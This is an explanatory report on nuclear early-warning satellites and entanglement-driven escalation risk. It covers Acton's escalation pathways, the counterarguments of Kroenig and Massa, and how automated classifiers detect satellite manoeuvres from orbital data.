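# AI-enabled space surveillance and the entanglement of nuclear early warning systems

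## Early-warning satellites and the systems that watch over them

Early-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of missile launches. The United States, Russia and China each operate them as part of their nuclear command and control, which comprises the sensors, links, command posts and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The satellites are dual-use because they also detect conventional missiles and help defences shoot them down. Analysts use the term "entanglement" when nuclear and non-nuclear forces share support systems, so that an attack on one affects the other. If a warning satellite stops working during a conventional war, or a foreign spacecraft approaches it, its owner may wonder whether a nuclear attack has begun.

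Armed forces and companies are building automated tools to spot such events, sort them and suggest a cause. It is still unclear whether these tools make a misreading more or less likely, and the answer depends largely on how the satellites work and what an outsider can observe of them.

### From launch to decision

A long-range missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of its flight, when its exhaust shines brightly in the infrared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, explains in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the satellites' sensors detect this heat against the background of the Earth. Other sources of heat on the ground make this harder. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) mentions that American warning satellites have picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The Soviet Oko satellites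 avoided part of this problem by detecting missiles against the background of space. According to *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), a post on the research site Russian strategic nuclear forces, this required operators to hold each satellite's position meticulously. Russia's current satellites, called Tundra, can apparently look straight down and so have more freedom in where they are positioned.

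Early-warning systems may combine two kinds of sensor. *EKS*, Hendrickx's history of the Russian system, describes scanning sensors that sweep a wide field for launches and more sensitive staring sensors that zoom in on a target and determine its trajectory. Once the missile's engines stop, its plume disappears and the warhead coasts. If the warhead follows a ballistic path, its speed and position at that moment determine the rest of its flight, so operators can estimate where it will land.

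Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, cites the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars detect the missile later. Erickson (2025), drawing on the same Pentagon report, writes that they can detect high-altitude missiles from thousands of kilometres away. Korda notes that the United States and Russia already wait for both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before authorising retaliation, a practice called dual phenomenology.

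An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to travel 10,000 kilometres, or about 330 kilometres a minute. If the satellite alert arrives four minutes after launch, about 26 minutes remain before impact. A radar beside the target cannot detect anything below its horizon, so it can detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres only once it is within about 3,400 kilometres, about ten minutes before impact. Placing a radar 1,500 kilometres further forward adds another four or five minutes. The time left for a decision is shorter in each case, because it takes time to assess the data, reach the leader, transmit an order and launch missiles from their silos.

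Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles on warning of an incoming strike, before it lands. A leader who plans to do this and waits for the radar warning may have only a few minutes to think. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave even less time. An early-warning satellite gives its alert eleven to sixteen minutes before radar does, and a state that loses the satellite loses that time. In a study of the Russian system, Podvig attributes the attention early warning receives to its role in nuclear command and "the unacceptably high cost of a potential error".

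### Three orbits

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator once a day, so it appears to stay over one spot. It can observe the same large region continuously, but it has a poor view of the poles. A rocket launched from the ground takes about five hours to reach it on the usual transfer path. But all geostationary satellites move around one narrow ring in the same direction at the same speed, so a spacecraft already in the ring can drift up to another and stay beside it, which is called a proximity operation. GAO considers the American warning satellites in this ring particularly vulnerable because they are few and their positions are predictable.

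They are also hard to watch. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a satellite at 36,000 kilometres returns less than a millionth of the echo it would return at 1,000. Observers on the ground rely mostly on telescopes, which need darkness and a clear sky.

A satellite in a highly elliptical orbit follows a long, stretched loop. Shephard Media's *Russia revives early warning satellite system with enhanced capabilities* gives its peak height as 40,000 to 50,000 kilometres. The satellite moves slowly there, so it spends hours over the northern hemisphere, including the Arctic, before passing fast and low over the other side of the Earth. Anyone trying to observe or attack it must account for its constantly changing distance and speed, although the low part of the orbit briefly brings it much closer.

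Low orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometres. Radars can track satellites there, and a missile from the ground can reach them in minutes. PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* reports that Russia used such a missile to destroy one of its own defunct satellites in 2021, and has since announced the S-500, a ground-based system that can hit low-orbit targets. A low satellite covers a small area and soon passes over the horizon, so continuous warning from this height requires many satellites. GAO reports that some Pentagon officials consider this an advantage, because damage to one satellite degrades a large constellation much less than it degrades a constellation of only a handful.

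### The three constellations in late 2026

The American system is moving from one generation of satellites to the next. Its oldest part, the Defense Support Program, began in 1970 and grew to 23 satellites, the last of which was launched in 2007 and failed the following year. Albon reports that the Space Force retired the remaining two in September 2026, after a final manoeuvring exercise, and moved them to a graveyard orbit above the geostationary ring. The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) now handles most early warning. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, counts six primary geostationary satellites and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. GAO counts ten in all by including sensors carried on other satellites.

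Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, the successor to SBIRS, is late. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) described the delay to its first launch, and at the beginning of October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field the new satellites. The planned number of satellites has also changed. *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* (Albon, 2024) gave it as five, and GAO now gives four. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* reports that a Senate panel tried to block the cancellation of warning satellites for polar coverage.

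After this the Pentagon means to abandon geostationary orbit for missile warning altogether, once the last satellites there wear out. The head of its Space Development Agency said so to reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to phase out use of geostationary satellites for missile warning*. Many smaller satellites in low orbit are to take over, with another 24 to 36 in medium orbit, between low and geostationary. The agency buys the low ones in batches called tranches:

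- Tranche 1 has 28 tracking satellites, by the count in U.S. Space Force's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite*.
- Tranche 2 has 54, as ASDNews' *Sierra Space Completes 1st 9 Satellite Structures* (2026) records.
- Tranche 3 has 72, at a cost of about $3.5 billion, as Oxford (2026), in *SDA expands Tracking Layer satellite awards and related missile defense contracts*, reports.

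A larger number of communications satellites will relay the data, and the agency expects to replace each satellite after roughly five years.

Most of the low-orbit tracking system has yet to be launched. The agency had put eight tracking satellites in low orbit by July 2024. Five launches will carry the Tranche 1 tracking satellites. *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, on the launch-schedule site Outrocket, lists one for the first half of 2027, and the site's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer B* lists another for later or an unspecified point that year. GAO found that the agency overestimates the readiness of some critical technology. SBIRS satellites can withstand the radiation of a nuclear explosion, but Colonel Rob Davis, who oversaw the purchase of such sensors, acknowledged in 2024 that the service had so far prioritized tracking over hardening in the new ones. For now, American warning depends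 on a few large satellites, each of which an adversary could identify, and losing any of them would weaken it.

Russia's position is less certain. Its older satellites had all stopped working by February 2015, judging by headlines in the *Blog archive* of the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, and the first Tundra satellite was launched that November. Russia has now launched six Tundras. A full constellation would have ten satellites, some of them geostationary. According to *Early warning*, the same website's overview page, four satellites can cover launch areas continuously but probably can't detect launches reliably. The page also lists working radars at eleven sites, so Russia does not depend on satellites alone.

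Outsiders cannot easily establish how many Tundra satellites work. *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (March 2025) counted three. That December, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), the same site concluded that perhaps one was left, because the others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections expected of a working satellite. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell objected that four of the satellites still reached their highest point over much the same longitudes as before. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, noticed that all four had begun to shift west together around September 2025, which suggested a planned move, and he was still picking up normal transmissions. On 1 January 2026 the site conceded that it might have been too quick, but maintained that the missing corrections were a bad sign. It had posted nothing further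 on the satellites by early December 2026. The best available figure is therefore "possibly four", and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same orbital data.

China does not say which of its satellites give warning of missiles. The Pentagon identifies some satellites in the Tongxin Jishu Shiyan (TJS) series, officially for testing communications technology, as infrared warning satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's judgement that China probably added two in geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. SpaceNews' *China launches new TJS satellite, commercial Kinetica-1 lofts 9 spacecraft* reports that TJS-13 and TJS-21 went into highly elliptical orbits, which would also suit missile warning. *China has successfully launched a Long March missile 5* reports the launch of TJS-25 in June 2026. Western analysts suspect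 that the series also includes satellites for radio eavesdropping and for inspecting other spacecraft, so any count of the warning satellites would be a guess. Because of this secrecy, another state could interfere with a Chinese warning satellite without knowing what it was.

### How warning satellites came to serve conventional war

The United States built the Defense Support Program to deter a Soviet first strike. During the Gulf War in 1991, its operators used the satellites to detect Iraqi launches of Scud missiles, which carried conventional warheads over a few hundred kilometres. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as proof of the system's "tactical versatility". Detecting such launches became a permanent part of the system's work. A caption in Buckley Space Force Base's *Distinguished Defense Support Program Satellite Retires From USSF* lists both theatre warning, for forces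 in a regional war, and strategic warning, for nuclear attack, as services that the Defense Support Program and SBIRS provide together. Space Systems Command calls SBIRS a crucial part of nuclear command and control.

Missile defence has tied the two roles more closely. A satellite that detects a launch can tell radar operators where to point the beam, and with better data it can help guide an interceptor. SatNews' *Missile Defense Agency Retires Two Missile Tracking Satellites* (2022) reports that two American test satellites, in orbit from 2009 until their retirement in 2022, showed that sensors in space can significantly improve missile defence. Some Tranche 2 satellites will carry fire-control sensors, whose tracks should be accurate enough to aim an interceptor. Another motive for the new constellation, according to GAO, is that the present satellites have trouble following hypersonic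 weapons, which manoeuvre and spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere.

An enemy that fires conventional missiles at an air base or a fleet thus has an ordinary military reason to blind these satellites, whether or not it plans to use nuclear weapons. But the satellites' owner has grounds to fear that the attack is the start of a nuclear war. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, argues that the Soviet Union developed conventional anti-satellite weapons to threaten the small number of American warning satellites, and that Moscow regarded, and still regards, the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening attack in a nuclear war. The means of attack have multiplied since. Raju and Erästö, in *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence*, list missiles fired from the ground, weapons already in orbit, directed energy such as lasers, electronic interference and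 cyber operations. These are all counterspace weapons, a term for any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying a satellite or its links.

### Space surveillance and the ambiguous event

Space surveillance means finding, tracking and interpreting objects in orbit. Russia monitors low orbits with its early-warning radars, supplemented by a dedicated radar complex in the North Caucasus. It monitors high orbits with telescopes, chiefly at a station in Tajikistan that can detect objects up to 40,000 kilometres away. The United States runs a worldwide network of radars and telescopes and publishes orbits for most of what it tracks. China launched two satellites in December 2025 to test "space target detection" (CGTN, *China launches Shijian-29A and B satellites*, 2025). Companies also sell tracking data, and independent observers argued publicly over the Tundra satellites.

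These people look for anomalies, which are departures from a satellite's usual behaviour, whatever the cause. An anomaly becomes an ambiguous event when the evidence fits both a harmless explanation and an attack. The unexplained westward shift of the Tundras was a mild example. Close approaches are more worrying. In the autumn of 2026, Russian satellites manoeuvred near a commercial satellite, and General Douglas Schiess said that intelligence officials were working to draw lessons from it (Harper, 2026, *Space Force chief*).

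A sensor may also be dazzled, meaning flooded with so much light that it temporarily cannot detect anything. A laser can cause this, but so can a large fire or the sun at a bad angle. A satellite's signal may be lost because of jamming or a dead power supply. Satellites can also break up, as the retired Russian eavesdropping satellite Luch did in its graveyard orbit on 30 January 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Russian Spy Satellite Destroyed by Suspected Debris Strike in Graveyard Orbit* (2026) reports that a piece of debris is suspected to have hit it. Since Luch was already out of service, there was little reason to suspect another cause. If a working warning satellite had broken up the same way during a tense week, a much faster and more certain explanation would have been needed.

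Some of this sorting can be done by a classifier, a program that assigns events to categories such as routine manoeuvre or hostile approach. A false positive occurs when the classifier labels a harmless event as hostile, and a missed detection occurs when it labels a hostile event as harmless.

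## How a satellite incident could lead to nuclear use

A classifier's mistake matters because of how people respond to it. James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) gives the most detailed account of how an attack on a dual-use satellite could end in nuclear war. Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He writes about inadvertent escalation, which happens when someone's deliberate act escalates a conflict and they did not expect it to.

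### Why warning satellites are targets

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) attributes the growing risk to four developments. Conventional weapons, including anti-satellite missiles, cyber weapons and precision munitions, are getting better at reaching warning and command systems. The United States increasingly relies on dual-use systems for nuclear command, and Russia and China probably do too. Since the Cold War, the United States has saved money by keeping fewer backups. Finally, all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the sensors and communications that support an enemy's conventional forces.

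Better weapons and more ambitious war plans make an attack on a warning satellite more likely. Heavier reliance on dual-use systems, with fewer backups, makes such an attack more damaging to nuclear command. Most of this still holds in late 2026. The US Air Force Secretary has since acknowledged that the country has weapons in orbit, as Novelly reported in *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (2026). In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warned in *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To* that the guardrails for such weapons are still missing. The shortage of backups may ease once the American low-orbit constellation is complete.

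Acton calls an attack "incidental" if it is meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also weakens nuclear command and control. He thinks China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack American warning systems in this way, and that even a few strikes could leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear attack.

The United States could acquire a similar incentive. Long-range hypersonic gliders fly too low for warning radars to detect them early, so satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. Acton argues that if the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russian and possibly Chinese warning satellites will gain a role in conventional war that they may not have now. American planners would then have a military reason to attack them, even though the satellites themselves had not changed.

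### One scenario, three routes

Suppose Russia is fighting a conventional war against NATO. Its missiles keep failing to reach air bases in Europe because American satellites detect each launch and give the defences time to prepare. Russia disables several of the satellites, intending only to get its conventional missiles through. Acton described much the same case in an interview reported in Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, and said that from the American side "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war". Acton's own article gives three ways in which such a crisis could get worse: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

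Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them first, or at least prepares to. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, a 2018 policy brief by Acton, Li and Zhao, describes the United States as unlikely to have this fear for now. Its missile submarines are very hard to find, so Russia could not expect to disarm it. If the United States lost a few satellites, fear of being disarmed would probably not be enough to push it into a nuclear strike.

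But the American response could frighten Russian leaders. The United States might disable Russian warning satellites in return, for instance to hide its own conventional strikes. Russia would then have only the few minutes of warning that radar gives, and it keeps much of its arsenal in silos, which an attacker can locate in advance. According to Acton and colleagues, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars detected an attack or were destroyed. It might also disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons. American intelligence officers would see these moves and might conclude that Russia meant to strike first.

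Misinterpreted warning takes fewer steps. American leaders learn that Russia has disabled the satellites and wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack will follow. They would have some grounds for this conclusion, because the same satellites help defend Europe against conventional missiles and the United States against a small nuclear strike, and Russia might disable them in preparation for either attack. Disabling them is therefore poor evidence of which attack Russia intends, and American leaders would have to rely on what they already believed about Russia.

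Better surveillance would not fully solve this problem. Even if a classifier correctly reported a Russian attack, people would still have to work out the attack's purpose. Automation could help more if a satellite had broken down, because clear evidence of a fault would remove the main reason for alarm. Cyber operations are harder to interpret. Acton points out that the owner of a warning system who finds foreign code in it may mistake espionage for sabotage.

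Even if American leaders understood Russia's purpose, they might worry about what would happen if the war later turned nuclear. American strategy includes damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them and intercepting some of those that remain. This takes excellent sensors and communications, especially to find mobile missiles. After losing several satellites, American leaders might fear that they would soon be unable to limit the damage and had to act before what Acton calls the damage-limitation window closed.

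Some readers took Acton to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China. In a preface he added later, he explains that he has long believed it could not. He worries that leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option of trying, partly because politicians might not realise how badly it would work.

Washington would probably start by protecting its remaining satellites, and Acton and colleagues do not expect it to go straight to nuclear weapons. It might bomb the anti-satellite weapons that seemed most threatening, perhaps deeper inside Russia than it had struck before, or it might issue nuclear threats. Moscow would then have to interpret those actions, with its own forces possibly at risk. A nuclear war that began this way would probably require several misjudgements in a row, so leaders would have several chances to stop, but the outcome would be hard to predict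 from the first incident.

### What governments have threatened

Governments try to deter attacks on their warning systems by threatening to retaliate. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the Pentagon raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that this category included attacks on command and control and on warning systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster.

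The Pentagon was vaguer in its 2022 review, where it kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" but did not specify which attacks. In January 2023 the United States told a United Nations working group that states could regard interference with missile-warning satellites as a precursor to more escalatory acts. That October a congressional commission predicted that a war with China or Russia would probably involve attacks on American assets in space, though its report is not official policy. An adversary could reasonably conclude that attacking a warning satellite might bring a nuclear response, but could not tell how likely that was.

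Russia has been more specific. Raju and Wan report that Russia's 2014 military doctrine classes disruption of missile warning or space monitoring as a military threat. In its 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack on critical government or military sites that would undermine its ability to respond with nuclear forces. Raju and Wan think this could cover some satellites.

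Russia kept that condition when it revised the principles in November 2024, but widened others. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) notes that the principles now cover aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed one. They also cover reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Information about a conventional air attack could therefore lead to a nuclear decision, so errors in Russia's warning of such attacks would also be dangerous.

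China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to a conventional attack on a satellite. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the promise, but foreign officials are less sure that China would keep it if its nuclear forces were attacked during a war. Raju and Wan mention Chinese writings on "proactive defence" that discuss taking offensive action, including pre-emption, on early warning of an attack. They expect China to respond harshly to any attack on its nuclear command system, though not necessarily with nuclear weapons.

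All three governments leave unclear, partly on purpose, which satellites they would defend in this way, how much interference they would tolerate and how they would respond. States have jammed and hacked satellites for years, and the United States has generally treated this as hostile behaviour short of force. But jamming a Russian warning satellite would disrupt its functioning, which Russia lists as a military threat. In 2022, after hackers claimed to have broken into Russia's space agency, its head said that disabling any country's satellites would be a cause for war.

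There is also little experience to go by. Raju and Wan point out that no state has ever physically struck another state's satellite. Wan adds that ministries within one government may judge the same incident differently. An analyst or a program can estimate the damage to a satellite, but no published scale converts that damage into the owner's likely response.

### How Russian and Chinese specialists see the risk

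*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) describes how specialists in Russia and China viewed these dangers. The Russian contributors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, think both sides would probably leave warning satellites alone in a conventional war. But they expect both sides to treat communications satellites in geostationary orbit as legitimate targets. If fighting began there, they see a very high probability that a few warning satellites would be destroyed by mistake.

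If Russia lost its warning satellites, they write, it might suspect an attack on its nuclear forces and begin preparing to launch. Under standard procedures it would then probably wait for ground radars to confirm the attack, or for an enemy to destroy the radars. Hypersonic gliders could remove this important safeguard. Warning radars might detect a glider only three or four minutes before impact, too late to launch missiles from their silos. Russia would have to decide whether to launch based on satellite data alone, which would make a false satellite alarm much more dangerous.

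The Russian authors also criticise their own country's strategists. Most assume that leaders go to war only by rational choice, and since nobody could gain from a nuclear war, these strategists largely ignore the possibility of starting one by accident. Acton thinks this confidence increases the danger, because leaders who consider inadvertent escalation improbable do less to prevent it in peacetime and are more inclined to see an ambiguous event as intentional during a war.

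In the same volume by Acton and colleagues, Tong Zhao and Li Bin describe similar confidence in China. Some Chinese experts have proposed destroying American warning satellites in a war over Taiwan so that conventional missiles could get past regional defences, much as in the European scenario. These experts expect Washington to recognise this as a limited military operation, because China cannot disarm the United States. Zhao and Li object that Washington might instead fear a small nuclear strike meant to frighten it into giving up. Some experts acknowledged the risk but blamed it on the American policy of launch under attack, and saw no reason for China to hold back.

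By contrast, most of the Chinese experts whom Zhao and Li interviewed doubted that anti-satellite weapons would bring a decisive advantage. China may therefore be less willing to use them than American officials believe. In a crisis, Americans might see Chinese anti-satellite units moving, expect an attack and strike first. These interviews are nearly ten years old and China has since expanded its own early-warning system, so expert opinion there may have changed.

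### The case against entanglement theory

Kroenig and Massa reject most of this reasoning in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They object that supporters of the theory talk about escalation spirals without explaining why any leader would choose to launch nuclear weapons. In their view, the theory depends almost entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state which fears for its nuclear arsenal will fire it while it still can.

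Kroenig and Massa consider this a false dilemma. Leaders in that position could negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons or attack the enemy's satellites and computer networks. They could also protect their nuclear forces by sending submarines to sea and dispersing mobile missiles. Launching first is worse than almost any of these if the enemy can retaliate, because it invites the attack that the leaders are trying to avoid. A small nuclear strike would not help much, because it frightens an enemy mainly by raising the prospect of a larger one, which a state with a vulnerable arsenal cannot convincingly threaten. Kroenig and Massa argue that if the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks in general, it should deter them here too.

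A simple calculation supports this argument. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy will launch a nuclear attack if a leader waits, *W* the loss from that attack, and *F* the loss from starting a nuclear war now. If waiting causes no loss when no attack comes, striking first reduces the expected loss only if *F* < *pW*, or *p* > *F*/*W*. When the enemy can retaliate in full, *F* is almost as large as *W*. If *F* is 90 percent of *W*, the leader must be more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming for striking first to reduce the expected loss.

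Warning systems are a special case in this calculation because a false warning raises the leader's estimate of *p*. In a launch under attack, the leader believes that enemy missiles are already in the air, so *p* seems close to one. Kroenig and Massa respond to concerns about irrational leaders by saying that such leaders might start a nuclear war for many other reasons. But a rational leader could also start one by acting on bad information, such as a misinterpreted warning.

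Their objection is stronger against the damage-limitation window, which resembles "use it or lose it" except that sensors are at risk instead of weapons. Russia could retaliate whether the United States attacked early or late, so a rushed attack would gain very little. Acton agrees that damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but he and his critics disagree about whether leaders would recognise this during a war. No historical case settles this.

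Kroenig and Massa also doubt that there would be time to escalate. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would arrive six minutes after radar detected it 100 kilometres away. A government could hardly identify it, decide how to respond and launch its missiles before then. This is a good argument about bombers, but it does not apply to satellites, because an enemy might disable a satellite hours or days before any further attack. That would leave plenty of time to put nuclear forces on alert. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts, or giving commanders authority to launch, might increase the risk of an accident. That risk is a large part of what concerns Acton and colleagues, who expect alerts to come early in a crisis.

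Kroenig and Massa argue that entanglement might even make war less likely. Dual-use weapons give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state that is losing its command system may decide to sue for peace. Leaders may also avoid attacking dual-use systems if they believe an attack could start a nuclear war. Yet Kroenig and Massa also advise the United States to keep such systems on its target lists and not to worry much about the consequences. American leaders who followed that advice would give up the caution that is supposed to keep entanglement safe.

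In 2021 they could reassure readers about China by arguing that it lacked a robust early-warning system and so could not react quickly to an attack. China's growing fleet of warning satellites has weakened that argument too. China may still intend to absorb an attack before retaliating, but it is gaining the ability to retaliate before the attack lands.

### What past attacks can prove

The best part of Kroenig and Massa's case is the historical record of conflicts that did not lead to nuclear use. During the Korean War, American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional raids and fought Soviet fighters. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in later clashes. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraq with B-52 bombers and cruise missiles and destroyed much of its command system, yet Saddam Hussein did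 not use chemical weapons.

Most of these cases involve aircraft, however, not attacks on warning systems. A government that detects a bomber can watch where it goes and what it drops, but one that has lost its warning satellites has a worse view of everything that follows, including the missile launches it fears most. Iraq is a closer comparison because the coalition did blind its leaders. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its opponents had hinted at nuclear retaliation if it used chemical ones. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there was no comparable attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state.

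On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to a radar building. A few days later, a drone targeted another early-warning radar near Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine, with no clear sign of damage. A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian missiles and drones. An American official said the radars had played no part in the war and expressed concern that Russia might see the strikes as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. If the Ukrainian account is correct, these were incidental attacks in Acton's sense.

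Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published policy arguably gave it grounds to consider them. This is evidence that a conventional attack on nuclear warning systems does not automatically lead to nuclear war. It is weaker evidence against Acton's claim that there is a serious risk. If each of two strikes had an independent one-in-ten chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would still be an 81 percent chance that neither did.

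The circumstances also favoured restraint. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The Armavir radar faces south, away from the northern routes that American intercontinental missiles would take, and Russia had working radars at other sites. It also quickly knew who had attacked and how. If a nuclear-armed state disabled several of the satellites an opponent used to watch its missile fields, the opponent would lose more important coverage and might not know the cause for some time.

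Russia faced a harder test in June 2025, after it had revised its nuclear policy to cover attacks by non-nuclear states with nuclear-armed backers. Wan recounts how Ukraine used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia in an operation called Spider Web. An estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not take up the call. Russia showed restraint again, this time after losing some of its nuclear forces, which makes the outcome in 2024 harder to dismiss as luck.

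However, Wan notes that the attack raised the question of whether Western governments were involved. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States in advance. If Russian leaders had believed that Washington helped plan the attack, they would have faced what looked like an attempt by a nuclear-armed opponent to destroy their nuclear forces. That is much closer to the situation Acton describes, and Russia's responses to the radar strikes and Spider Web do not show how it would respond in that situation.

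## Noticing that a satellite has moved or changed its behaviour

Operators soon learn when their own warning satellite goes silent. But when a foreign spacecraft changes course towards that satellite, they have to infer the change from radar echoes, points of light in telescopes and radio signals, often detected hours apart.

### Sensors and the gaps between them

Besides its ground-based radars and telescopes, the United States has satellites that observe the geostationary ring from close by, under its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program. These satellites do not have to wait for night or clear weather. In April 2026 the Space Force chose 14 companies to work on their successors, according to Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards 14 Companies Space Domain Awareness Contracts Under “Andromeda”* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Space Systems Command awards $1.8 billion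 Andromeda contracts for space-based SDA* adds that the successor programme relies on machine learning to classify objects and detect anomalies.

The American government's ground sensors are unevenly spread around the world, which leaves gaps in coverage. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) describes how the Space Force fills some of these gaps with commercial data. The Space Force has bought telescope observations to improve its monitoring of the southern hemisphere, and radio-frequency services that identify and locate satellites by their transmissions. Its main buying office spent $76.8 million on commercial space data and analysis between January 2023 and September 2025, though this included images of the Earth. Some officials still hesitated to buy because of licence costs, restrictions they thought applied, and doubts about long-term access.

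On 22 October 2026 the Space Force chose the first six tracking companies for its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. They will provide a regular service in peacetime and more capacity in a crisis. *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* (Albon, 2026) lists them as Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, the Australian firm EOS and the Canadian firm Northstar. Officials told reporters that operators already trust these firms and would turn to them if an event in orbit required more tracking. In the 2025 pilot, four unnamed companies shared $1.1 million for 90 days of work.

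Even with this help, nobody observes most satellites continuously. According to Space-Track, the public American catalogue, every object is tracked at least once a day, but some orbits may be withheld for national security reasons. Observations of a geostationary satellite usually come hours to days apart. A spacecraft that fires its engine just after one observation can travel a long way before the next.

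### Predicting an orbit and checking the prediction

When a satellite is not firing its engine, gravity, air resistance and the pressure of sunlight determine its path. Analysts can therefore detect a manoeuvre by calculating the satellite's orbit from past observations, predicting where it should be at the next one, and comparing the prediction with the new observation. If the difference is too large to be ordinary error, the satellite has probably manoeuvred. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (Zhou, Armellin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as simple but heavily dependent on the accuracy of the original orbit and the noise in the new measurement.

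Even a small burn soon shifts a satellite noticeably from its expected position. If a satellite in a circular orbit changes its forward speed by Δ*v*, each orbit takes a slightly different time, and after a time *t* the satellite is roughly 3Δ*v* × *t* from where it would have been. A change of 0.1 metres per second puts it about 26 kilometres from that position after a day.

It is harder to know how much error to expect in a predicted position. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) estimates this error for two satellites that came close together in October 2026: Cosmos 2612, a Russian military satellite, and ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar-imaging satellite. The paper uses two-line element sets, short public records from which anyone can compute a satellite's position. Because these records include no estimate of their own accuracy, the paper compares the position that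 each record predicted with the position in a later one, using a period before the encounter and leaving out apparent manoeuvres. The table gives the error that 95 percent of predictions stayed within.

| Age of the orbit record | ICEYE-X36 | Cosmos 2612 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.31 km | 0.32 km |
| 1 day | 1.04 km | 0.76 km |
| 3 days | 5.5 km | 2.9 km |
| 7 days | 32 km | 21 km |
| 14 days | 175 km | 120 km |

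Between one day and 14 days, the error grew more than a hundredfold, whereas the displacement from a burn would grow only fourteenfold. Observing a satellite more often therefore makes smaller burns detectable.

To set a threshold, Buitrago Montenegro looked at three quantities for each pair of successive records: the change in the orbit's size, the change in its tilt, and the mismatch between predicted and reported position. Each became a score,

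*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the median comes from the satellite's own quiet period and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far values typically lie from it. A few wild records barely affect either number. The program flagged any score above 5 or below −5.

Cosmos 2612 passed this threshold easily. It scored about 4,000 in May, when it changed the tilt of its orbit, a manoeuvre that required a velocity change of at least 117 metres per second. It scored more than 19,000 on 30 September, when it climbed to a higher orbit. But the program also flagged 23 events on ICEYE-X36 over seven months, most of them equivalent to velocity changes of a few hundredths of a metre per second. If the errors followed a bell curve, a score high enough to be flagged would occur less than once in a million comparisons, and this satellite had only about 2,300. Either the errors are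 much more erratic than a bell curve or the satellite was making tiny adjustments, and the data are not enough to tell which. The flags also caused a problem for an early version of the analysis, which used them to decide which satellite had caused the approach, because both satellites had some.

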